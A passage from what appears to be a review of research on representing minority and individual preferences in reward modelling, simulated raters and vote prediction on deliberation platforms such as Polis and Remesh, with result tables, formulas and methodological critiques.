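In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) did vary the size of the minority. They compare their method with MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method meant to protect groups that do badly under a single reward. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. A group that supplies 1% of the judgments therefore gets a reward model trained on 1% of the data. SharedRep-RLHF also prioritizes the worst-off group, but its reward models share components, as LoRe's do, and each group has its own weights on them. The majority's judgments can then help train the components that the minority's reward model uses.

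In one test, a language model continues the opening words of film reviews. The majority wants short text. The minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity, so both groups value brevity. In another test, the language model solves school maths problems. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%, but beyond that the majority wants brevity, while the minority wants a long step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score in each test.

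| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate reward models | Reviews: shared components | Maths: separate reward models | Maths: shared components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, a language model trained with both groups' true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

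On reviews, sharing helped at every size and closed between 34% and 44% of the gap to that benchmark. A minority with 1% of the data did better with shared components than a minority with 20% of the data with a separate reward model. This is good evidence that a small group can benefit from the majority's judgments when the two have something in common.

However, the minority's score doesn't show which of its preferences were better met. Brevity can contribute up to 0.3 to the score, so the gain of 0.097 for the 1% minority could come entirely from shorter reviews, which the majority wants too. The minority would then be better off, but its distinctive preference for positive reviews would be no better represented. Separate scores for sentiment and brevity would show how much each contributed to the gain.

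The maths results are harder to interpret. Shared components were much better for minorities of up to 10%, but worse at 15% and 20%. This may be because a larger group has enough data for its own reward model, so sharing mainly adds the majority's influence. But that doesn't explain why the minority's score under shared components fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share of the data grew, or why separate reward models did worst at 5%. Differences between training runs may explain some of this. The reported margins of error, which are at most 0.004, presumably measure variation between test problems, not between runs.

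The main comparison is also only with separate reward models, so it doesn't show whether the minority would do better or worse under a pooled model. Both methods start with known groups, but a developer with real data would have to find the groups first.

Mukherjee and colleagues also argue for sharing on theoretical grounds. With separate reward models, the bound on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments from that group, whereas their bound for shared components shrinks with the square root of the total number of judgments. For a group that supplies 1% of the judgments, that would make the bound about ten times smaller, if the other terms stay the same. But the claim can't hold for every group as stated. A group that has supplied no judgments could have any weights on the components, so the model's estimate of its reward could be badly wrong however much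 data the majority supplies. Sharing reduces how much a model has to learn from a minority's judgments, but the model still needs enough of them to estimate the minority's weights.

### Why a faithful model of a minority can fail

Before adding a model's judgments, a developer may want to check whether the model can stand in for a human rater. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when different raters have judged different items. The test takes a random sample of items, draws three human judgments for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then compares how much the judgments agree before and after the replacement, and repeats this hundreds of times with new samples. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

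To see what this means for minority views, suppose ten raters form two groups that give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question. The table shows how often, on average, two judgments in a panel of three agree.

| Size of the groups | Three humans | Two humans and a copy of the larger group | Two humans and a copy of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 80% | 87% | 33% |
| 7 and 3 | 53% | 64% | 38% |
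| 5 and 5 | 44% | 48% | 48% |

With one dissenter, two humans drawn at random agree 80% of the time. A copy of the majority agrees with each human 90% of the time, so it raises the average to 87%. A perfect copy of the dissenter agrees with each human only 10% of the time and would fail badly. Only when the groups are about the same size can copies of both pass. (The actual test uses a measure that corrects agreement for chance, but the same logic applies.)

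Omar and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. The researchers consider this correct because the test is meant to protect what the raters have in common. But a developer who accepts simulated raters only if they pass could reject the accurate simulations of minority raters and keep the ones that resemble the majority.

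Omar and colleagues suggest that developers who want to represent different perspectives run the test within each group. They did so on the 350 fully judged conversations in DICES, using 13 overlapping groups based on age, education, gender and race. Four language models passed with all the raters pooled: two versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Passing 13 tests is harder than passing one, so a single failure could be due to chance, but it seems less likely that chance would make all three models fail in the same group. The models made one judgment per conversation without imitating any particular rater, so the results are evidence of whose judgments a model's default judgments resemble.

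A model can also agree with people too well. Across 20 datasets of text, images, video and audio, language models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of the 71, agreement rose when the model's judgment replaced a human one. This helps a researcher who wants one reliable label per item, but it may mean that the model matches the majority more often than a typical rater does, which would be a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people differ. Omar and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowed margin.

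### How much individual difference real data contains

People disagree about which outputs they prefer. Omar and colleagues measured agreement between human raters with a score that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.28 in MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between text responses, and at most 0.12 in their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos and speech. But careless or undecided raters would also produce low agreement, so a model can preserve a rater's individual differences only if they show up repeatedly in that rater's judgments.

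Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to measure these repeated differences in PRISM and Community Alignment. Their method (RBD for short) uses almost the same formula as LoRe, but splits each rater's weights into two parts:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is the embedding of a prompt and response from a pretrained reward model, and $V$ contains the shared components. All raters share the weights $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is rater $u$'s deviation from them. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative. After fitting the model, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero. Any resulting loss of accuracy measures what the model learned about individuals.

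For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 raters who had judged responses in English, with a median of 225 pairs per rater. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for models with at least five components.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, with no fitting | 64% |
| LoRe | 61% |
| RBD with individual terms | 67% |
| RBD without individual terms | 67% |

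Removing the individual terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Predicting a rater's choices with another rater's fitted reward also worked about as well as using their own, both here and in PRISM. All of the improvement over the pretrained reward model came from the weights that all raters share.

The penalty on the individual terms doesn't seem to explain this, because removing it made no difference. Nor does a lack of data, at least in Community Alignment, where the 37 raters with 250 pairs or more didn't benefit from individual terms. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted the model to 140 raters and adapted it to 60 new ones. With five pairs from each new rater, the adapted model was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when it treated them like everyone else. With 50 pairs, it was right 66.1% of the time, so adapting still hadn't helped.

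If a developer used this model for most-likely filling of the Community Alignment matrix, nearly all raters would get the same prediction for a given pair. That would erase almost all the disagreement about the pair, even though this model had the best accuracy of those in the table. The shared preferences may also be specific to the dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues used the shared weights from PRISM to predict choices in Community Alignment, the predictions were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model and about 70% for weights fitted to Community Alignment itself. The raters in the two datasets may want different things on average, or the lower accuracy may come from differences in the prompts and responses.

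### The correction to LoRe's results

The 61% for LoRe is much lower than the accuracies Bose and colleagues published. Eldagla and colleagues write that their private correspondence with Bose's group indicates that a bug in the released code affected the published numbers. The code gave the reward model each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98% with the bug, but fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model, when both responses had the same format. Testing on held-out pairs didn't expose the problem because they had the same flaw as the training pairs.

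On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe also memorized its training pairs, getting 99.5% of them right but only 61% of the held-out pairs. RBD got 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of the held-out pairs right, so LoRe's individual weights appear to have fitted chance patterns in each rater's record. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison. They tuned their own penalties and ran LoRe without its penalty for departing from the pretrained reward model. They argue that this setting favours LoRe because a larger penalty pushes its components toward that model.

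### What the missing individual differences could mean

A method that finds no individual differences may be bad at detecting them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated raters who like and dislike different traits, such as confidence or formatting, so that two raters had opposite preferences on 37% of response pairs. On one split of this data, a single shared reward predicted 52% of choices correctly, while each rater's own fitted reward predicted 91%. LoRe with one component did no better than chance, because without negative weights it predicts the same choices for everyone. With two components, it matched RBD's result with one.

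The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM itself. They divided the raters into two groups, chose a direction in the embedding, and altered the data so that one group always preferred responses further along that direction and the other preferred the opposite. With about 15 pairs per rater, test accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM's short records are therefore long enough to reveal at least some individual preferences.

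But the planted preference was very strong. At the weakest setting reported, it was half as large as the typical difference between two responses in the embedding. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the difference along each one would be a 64th of the total, and the planted preference would be about 32 times as large as that. Real preferences could be much weaker and still matter to people. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their result doesn't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embedding represents differently.

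The embedding is a plausible cause because it comes from a reward model trained to give each response one score for all raters. That training does little to preserve distinctions that divide people but don't affect the average. When Eldagla and colleagues looked for directions that represent particular concepts, the ones for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction). A model built on this embedding would have difficulty representing someone who cares about one but not the other.

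An average over 200 raters can also hide the effect of a small group. As in the earlier example of the politeness labels, a 3% minority that differs from everyone else on one pair in ten can change overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The measured effect of the individual terms varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The result is good evidence against large, widespread differences that this model could use, but much weaker evidence against differences limited to a small minority.

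The real datasets also don't show which held-out pairs were contested. In the artificial test of CoPL, the researchers could count the pairs on which the groups disagreed. In Community Alignment, many prompts had only one rater, so nobody knows whether another rater would have chosen differently. The prompts with at least ten raters would allow a stronger test, since a model that preserves minority views should predict who dissents better than one that treats all raters alike.

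## Simulated raters compared with the people they imitate

Nobody can check an invented rater's individual judgments, but researchers can simulate real people and compare the simulations' judgments with those people's own judgments of the same things. A method that misrepresents real people is unlikely to do better with invented ones.

### How developers create simulated raters

The usual way to simulate a rater is to prompt a language model with a profile, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In 2023, AlpacaFarm set an early standard for how well simulated judgments can approximate human feedback. Kirk and colleagues note that developers now routinely use language models as judges. But approximating the feedback of raters as a whole is easier than approximating the feedback of each rater.

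Jury Learning, from 2022, models real raters. It represents texts, raters and demographic groups as vectors and uses them to predict individual votes, according to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement. A developer can then choose the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, even if 90 of the 100 raters in the dataset are men. Each juror is a model of someone in the data, so the jury can give women's views more weight but can't add a view that no rater holds.

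A third option is to invent combinations of demographic traits. In 2023, Wan and colleagues published a method that uses raters' demographics to predict how much they will disagree about a text. It doesn't require the raters' identities, so a developer can enter combinations that nobody in the data has, such as a retired Hindu man with a graduate degree. The model then has to rely on what it learned separately about retired people, Hindus, men and people with graduate degrees, so it may miss whatever is specific to the combination.

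The developer also has to decide how common each trait should be. Only eight of the 530 people in PRISM-X, or 1.5%, are Muslim. If a developer drew each simulated rater's religion evenly from the ten categories the survey names, 10% of the simulated raters would be Muslim. But simulated raters who share a profile may all express the same idea of what such a person thinks, when real people with that profile would disagree. Xu and Jurgens warn that group identity doesn't uniformly predict individual judgments, and they cite work in which demographic traits did not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks.

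### What added rows do to the totals

Suppose 100 people judge an item and 20% of them dissent from the majority. A developer adds 100 simulated raters, of whom only 5% dissent. The combined data contains 25 dissenters among 200 raters, or 12.5%. In general, if $n$ people dissent at rate $p$ and $m$ simulated raters dissent at rate $q$, the combined share is

$$\frac{np + mq}{n + m}$$

With 900 simulated raters instead of 100, the share falls to 6.5%. All 20 human dissenters are still in the data, but they now make up 2% of the rows.

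As with independent random draws, matching the share of people who dissent on each item doesn't preserve which views go together. Suppose the same 20 of 100 people dissent on two items, and 100 simulated raters each dissent 20% of the time on each item independently. Only about four simulated raters will dissent on both, so combining the two groups lowers the share of raters who dissent twice from 20% to about 12%.

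Adding rows also makes a dataset look more informative than it is if the simulated raters make the same mistakes. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two raters correlate at $r$, the error in the average of $M$ raters has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\big(1 + (M-1)r\big)$$

Averaging independent raters would give $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so $M$ correlated raters carry as much information as

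$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

independent ones. The table shows how quickly even a modest correlation uses up the benefit of adding raters.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 100 simulated raters | Worth of 1,000 simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The total can't exceed $1/r$, however many raters a developer adds. The correlations in the table are only illustrations, but simulated raters that run on the same language model probably share errors. If the model misreads a joke in one response, it is likely to misread it for most profiles. The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every simulated rater understates dissent by the same amount on every item, averaging more of them won't reduce that error.

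### Simulating 530 people who could be asked

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original 1,500 PRISM raters, nearly two years after they had first taken part. Each person talked to four language models at once, all based on Meta's Llama models:

- a generic model,
- a model fine-tuned on the pooled judgments of PRISM's raters,
- a model fine-tuned on the same judgments with a separate learned representation of each person,
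- a generic model with a description of the person in its prompt.

Each person completed four rounds, talking about anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening message and picked the best of the four responses. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes before ranking the models and rating each from 0 to 100. The models appeared in random positions under names such as "Model A", so nobody could tell which was which.

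Kirk and colleagues also set up a simulated rater for each person by giving GPT-4o the person's demographics, a description of their values, and their own statement of how an AI should behave. The statements dated from 2023, but 92% of people agreed that theirs still represented their preferences. In one version, which I call the reader, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, the talker, it held its own conversations on the same theme before ranking the models.

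Neither version received any of the person's past judgments, so the experiment tests simulation from a description alone. Kirk and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0.1. At that setting a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so the rankings are closer to most-likely filling than to random draws.

### The right overall ranking from the wrong individual ones

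Kirk and colleagues used the 1,855 rounds without technical errors to estimate how likely each model was to be a person's favourite. The chances were 31% for the individually fine-tuned model, 30% for the pooled one, 22% for the generic one and 17% for the one with a description in its prompt. The simulated raters' figures correlated with these at 0.99 for the reader and 0.98 for the talker.

A high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The simulated figures were typically off by about one percentage point, which is also the gap between the two fine-tuned models, and they put those two in the wrong order. A simulated rater could also get close to the overall ranking without any information about individuals, because always preferring the longer conversation would tend to put the fine-tuned models on top. People and simulated raters favoured longer conversations to a similar degree,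 and the fine-tuned models wrote about 300 characters more per conversation than the other two.

Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare individual rankings. Four models form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. As a benchmark, they measured each person's own consistency by turning the person's ratings into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking the person gave in the same round.

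| What is compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Talker | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| People's overall ranking, used for everyone | about 0.18 | 59% | 31–33% |
| Reader | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The middle row is an approximation based on the paper's estimates of how often people prefer each model to each other model; the paper doesn't report it. It shows how well a developer would do by giving everyone the same ranking. The talker did worse than that on tau and no better on favourites. The reader did slightly better on tau and clearly better on favourites, but it had read what the person wrote to each model, and those replies can reveal which model someone likes. An invented rater would lack this advantage.

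A simulated rater can beat chance and still preserve almost no information about who disagrees with the majority. Assigning every rater the overall ranking erases all minority views about these models, yet it scores between the two simulations.

Kirk and colleagues break down the simulations' accuracy only by the theme of the conversation. The theme made no clear difference to the reader's accuracy. The talker's tau was 0.06 when people could discuss anything, 0.14 for emotional wellbeing and 0.17 for personal values, perhaps because a profile contains more information about someone's values than about what else is on their mind.

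The overall average can hide poor results for minorities, because even a tau of zero for 5% of people would lower it by only 0.01. A breakdown by group would be more useful, but some groups are too small for precise estimates. The sample has at most 32 rounds from its eight Muslims, so an estimate of how often the reader picks their favourite would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. Comparing the 190 Christians with the 270 non-religious people is feasible, and Kirk and colleagues have released the paired data needed to do it.

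### How position affected the rankings

Since the models appeared in random order, each position should hold the favourite 25% of the time.

| Who ranked the models | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 29% |
| Reader | 34% | 15% |
| Talker | 45% | 7% |

When position has no effect, a rater chooses the last model a quarter of the time. The talker chose it in only 7.2% of rounds, so at most 29% of its choices (four times 7.2%) can have been unaffected by position. For the reader, the limit is 60%.

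Randomizing the order of the models keeps position bias from favouring any one model overall, which helps explain how the simulations recovered the overall ranking. It doesn't make the individual rankings more accurate. It also makes the simulated raters look more varied than they are, because two simulated raters with the same profile can choose different favourites if they see the models in different orders. A developer who measured diversity by counting disagreements among simulated raters would count this noise as diversity. If every simulated rater saw the same order, position bias would become a shared error that adding raters couldn't average out.

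### Less variety in the conversations

The talker also had to choose what to discuss. Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's messages into an embedding and measured the distance between every two people who had discussed the same theme, then did the same for the simulated raters. In all four themes, the simulated conversations were much more alike than the real ones. The two sets of distances hardly overlapped, differing by more than 0.90 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most.

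Simulated raters tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the human raters brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which makes language models avoid raising politically sensitive topics. If simulated raters used for augmentation choose their own prompts, they may never produce the items that would reveal a minority view.

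A developer can avoid this by supplying the topic. But when Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's real opening message and let it continue from there, its accuracy barely changed. Tau was about 0.1, and it picked the right favourite in about 32% of rounds. The narrow choice of topics therefore wasn't the main reason for the talker's poor individual rankings.

The conversations differed in style too. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Simulated raters flattered the assistant much more than people did (an average of 3.4 against 1.2) and repeated details from their profiles much more (3.6 against 1.4). The repetition suggests that a few lines of description influenced simulated raters more than the same facts influence a real person's conversation.

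The assistants also wrote differently to simulated raters than to people. The fine-tuned models tended to become more flattering when a person did, but slightly less flattering when a simulated rater did. The assistants were also more opinionated and more specific with simulated raters. Simulated raters were therefore judging different text from the people they imitated, as well as judging it differently. None of these measures directly shows that simulated raters' preferences are less varied, since people can discuss similar things and still disagree about the responses.

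### Fine-tuning on one person's judgments

PRISM-X also uses real people's judgments to measure how much a model gains from learning about individuals. The individually fine-tuned model represents each person as a weighted mix of ten shared components, much as LoRe does, and uses that mix to adjust the text it writes. People picked this model's opening response in 31.8% of rounds and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After the full conversations, people preferred the individual model to the pooled one about 51% of the time and rated it 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

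Training on PRISM at all mattered much more than adding individual terms. People rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the generic one, although much of this advantage disappears after adjusting for response length. The small gain from individual terms fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that such terms did not improve predictions of people's choices in PRISM.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that most people share enough preferences to benefit from the same training. They also point out that the pooled model may already adapt to individuals through their prompts. If devout people tend to ask about faith, a model can learn to give the answers they prefer without knowing who is asking. This wouldn't help someone whose preferences differ from those of other people who ask the same thing. The published averages can't show whether the individual model helped everyone a little or a few people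 a lot.

### Whether newer simulators would do better

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Kirk and colleagues say their results describe a common but relatively naive method, not the best that simulation can achieve, and they point to several more advanced methods. HumanLM (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulator whose written account of a user's state of mind fits how real users behave. A 2025 method trains simulators to stay in character over a long conversation, and DeepPersona, also from 2025, writes life stories with hundreds of attributes. Kirk and colleagues didn't run any of these on the 530 people, so their experiment doesn't show whether better simulators would recover individual rankings.

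A stronger model would probably reduce the position bias, and training on real behaviour could make simulated conversations more natural. Neither would add information missing from the profile. Even a perfect model given only the profile could predict only how often people with that profile choose each response. Giving the model some of the person's past judgments might help more, but PRISM-X didn't test that.

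The failures among Latinx raters in the test by Omar and colleagues suggest that newer models don't automatically remove the problem. Kirk and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which simulated users were too cooperative and too similar in style, which made the systems being tested look more successful than they were.

### How consistent the people are

People contradict themselves, so no simulated rater could match them perfectly. The comparison with people's own ratings allows for some of this inconsistency. However, each person ranked and rated the same conversations in one sitting, so the benchmark measures only how well their rankings and ratings agree. Asking them to rank the conversations again a month later might show less consistency and make the simulations look better by comparison.

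On the other hand, people's consistency isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose each person has a stable favourite, names it with probability $a$, and otherwise picks one of the other three models at random. Two independent answers then agree with probability

$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{3}$$

For this to equal 69%, $a$ must be about 82%. A simulated rater that always named the person's stable favourite would match 82% of their answers, because only the person's answer could be a mistake. The reader's 40% is far below both figures.

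*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reported the 44 contradictory pairs of scores mentioned near the beginning, has the best evidence on repeated ratings in PRISM. It identifies 683 pairs of near-duplicate items in which the same person scored both items. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The 44 contradictory pairs are among those 136, and their scores differ by 35 points on average.

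Some of the paper's other figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs. But if 80% of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by more than 58 on average, far more than the 44 cases do. The paper also reports that the typical rater contradicted themselves on 56% of their pairs, which fits an overall rate of 20% only if a few very consistent raters supplied a large share of the pairs.

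Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Even if that rate applied to choices between two models, people would repeat 75% of their choices, while the reader ordered only 61% of pairs correctly. Human inconsistency therefore explains part of the simulations' error but probably not most of it.

Some judgments aren't worth reproducing because the person had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 contradictions to this. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it doesn't matter if a simulated rater fails to predict one of those scores. Another 14 contradictions involved responses that people could reasonably see in more than one way. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good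 role model. A model that predicts both scores as likely would represent this person better than one that confidently predicts either.

Removing inconsistent raters before building simulations can also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive judgments. Another possible explanation is that people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. In that case, the filter would remove people partly for using the middle of the scale, including some who sincerely see less harm.

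### Asking a model how people will divide

A developer who needs only the share of people who hold each view can ask a language model to estimate it directly, without simulating individual raters. Reasoning might help, since the model could consider how different people would react before it answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset.

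Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 series models, which were trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as maths. The chat models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. For each dataset, the researchers selected up to 200 contested items on which between a third and half of the raters held the minority view. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of raters when the prompt contained no examples.

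| What raters judged | Chat model, answers at once | Chat model, reasons first | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Writing out their reasoning helped chat models on all five datasets. Reasoning-trained models did worse than chat models that reasoned first, though in four of five comparisons they still did better than chat models that answered immediately. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help them. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that, in 85% of cases, the reasoning-trained model focused on the rating guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with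 a single right answer may encourage reasoning-trained models to make this assumption.

None of these averages is good. Because the minority share always lies between a third and a half, a model that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 0.17. Every figure in the table is higher than that, so the models were usually too confident in one side or chose the wrong one. A model can also do well on this test by hedging. A small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human judgments had an error of only 0.09 on contested chatbot responses, yet in a random sample its predictions barely correlated with how much raters disagreed.

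The larger models also had difficulty identifying which items people disagree about. In the random sample of chatbot responses, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was between 0.14 and 0.18 for all three kinds of model, compared with about 0.37 for hate speech. Adding five examples to the prompt made the predicted shares for chatbot responses less accurate in every comparison. People agreed on four of the five example items, which may have biased the models toward predicting agreement.

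Asking a model directly what share of people would give an answer worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely human answer and counting the results. On contested items, the direct question gave the better estimate in 98% of comparisons. Repeatedly asking for the most likely answer mostly returns the majority view. A developer who creates ten simulated raters by running nearly the same prompt ten times could also get mostly the majority view.

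The study used models from early 2025 and didn't try to predict any individual's judgment, so it doesn't show how well current models would simulate a particular person. But its results are a reason not to assume that larger models will solve the problem. Larger models were better at predicting the majority's label in 26 of 30 comparisons, but they were better at predicting how people split on contested items in only 17.

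## Evidence from online deliberation platforms

Online deliberation platforms let thousands of people discuss a policy by voting on one another's short statements. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how Taiwan used the platform Polis to gather views on regulating Uber, and how the United Nations uses Remesh, a commercial platform, in peacebuilding. Each rater votes on only a few of the statements, so most of the rater-by-item matrix is empty. Both platforms predict the missing votes before identifying opinion groups or selecting statements for officials to read. Predicted votes can therefore change what officials learn about public opinion, even if nobody trains a language model on them.

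### How Polis fills gaps with averages

In a Polis conversation, raters see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns these votes into opinion groups:

1. Record each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0.
2. Fill each gap with the average of the real votes on that statement, and drop raters with fewer than seven votes.
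3. Place the raters on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the strongest patterns in the matrix, much as a singular value decomposition does.
4. Move raters with few votes away from the centre of the map.
5. Divide the map into two to five groups using k-means, which assigns each rater to the group with the nearest centre.

Step 3 subtracts the statement's average from every vote, so a filled gap becomes zero. Raters with few votes therefore land near the centre of the map whatever they think. Step 4 is meant to correct this by multiplying a rater's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number the rater voted on.

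The correction is only partial. Suppose 70% of raters agree with every statement and the other 30% disagree with every one. The average vote is 0.4, so the majority's votes are 0.6 above average and the dissenters' votes are 1.4 below it. If most raters have voted on everything, the centres of the two groups are at about 0.6 and −1.4. The table shows where the correction places raters with fewer votes.

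| Share of statements voted on | Majority rater | Dissenter | Centre nearest to the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | −1.40 | dissenters |
| 25% | 0.30 | −0.70 | dissenters |
| 5% | 0.13 | −0.31 | majority |

K-means puts a dissenter who has voted on less than about 8% of the statements in the majority's group. It never puts a majority member in the dissenters' group, because the majority is closer to the average. If everyone had voted on 5% of the statements, both groups would move toward the centre together and k-means could still separate them. The problem affects dissenters who have voted on few statements in a conversation where other people have voted on many.

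It is realistic for raters to vote on only about 5% of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters in the Taiwanese conversation about Uber voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements. The seven-vote minimum excludes only people who voted on less than 4% of those statements.

The first few votes may be more informative than in this example, because Polis tends to start by showing raters the statements that best separate people. Small and colleagues warn that this can make the correction too strong. They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as votes, which made the correction too weak in heavily moderated conversations.

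Polis uses the filled-in votes only to map and group people. It counts real votes to estimate what share of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies those shares to measure consensus. If 90% of one group and 20% of another agree, the score is 0.18. If 60% of both groups agree, the score is 0.36, even if the second group is much smaller. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if the software has identified it as a group.

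### How Remesh predicts votes from text

In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) list six tasks on Polis that language models could help with, ordered roughly from safest to riskiest, with vote prediction last. Remesh already predicts votes with the STUMP model, which Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*.

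STUMP uses a language model to convert each statement into an embedding $e$. It learns a short vector $u$ for each rater and a matrix $W$ that all raters share. In its basic form, the predicted probability that the rater agrees is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sigma\big(u \cdot W^\top e\big)$$

The matrix $W$ shortens the embedding, which may have hundreds of numbers, to the length of the rater's vector. The formula resembles those of LoRe and PReF, except that it scores one statement instead of comparing two responses. Because a statement's vector comes from its text, STUMP can make predictions for statements that nobody has voted on.

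Konya and colleagues claim that the number of votes needed from each rater stays constant as a consultation grows. If 1,000 people each vote on 20 of 500 statements, real votes fill 1 in 25 cells of the matrix, and the rest are predicted. With 2,000 people and 1,000 statements, 20 votes per person would still be enough on their claim, and real votes would fill 1 in 50 cells. This is practical for large consultations, but predictions would make up a larger share of the final matrix.

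According to Revel and Pénigaud, Remesh's predictions are 75 to 80% accurate. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree, since a model that always predicted agreement might be just as accurate.

### Measuring what happens to the group

In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate predictions also preserve the overall pattern of opinion. They used 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make, a civic technology platform. The four from Make are new public datasets with almost 90,000 raters in total. The table shows how much the consultations differ, with densities calculated from the published counts.

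| Consultation | Platform | Raters | Statements | Votes per statement | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Europe, in 22 languages | Make | 54,421 | 4,366 | 204 | 0.4% |
| French healthcare | Make | 25,058 | 1,331 | 170 | 0.7% |
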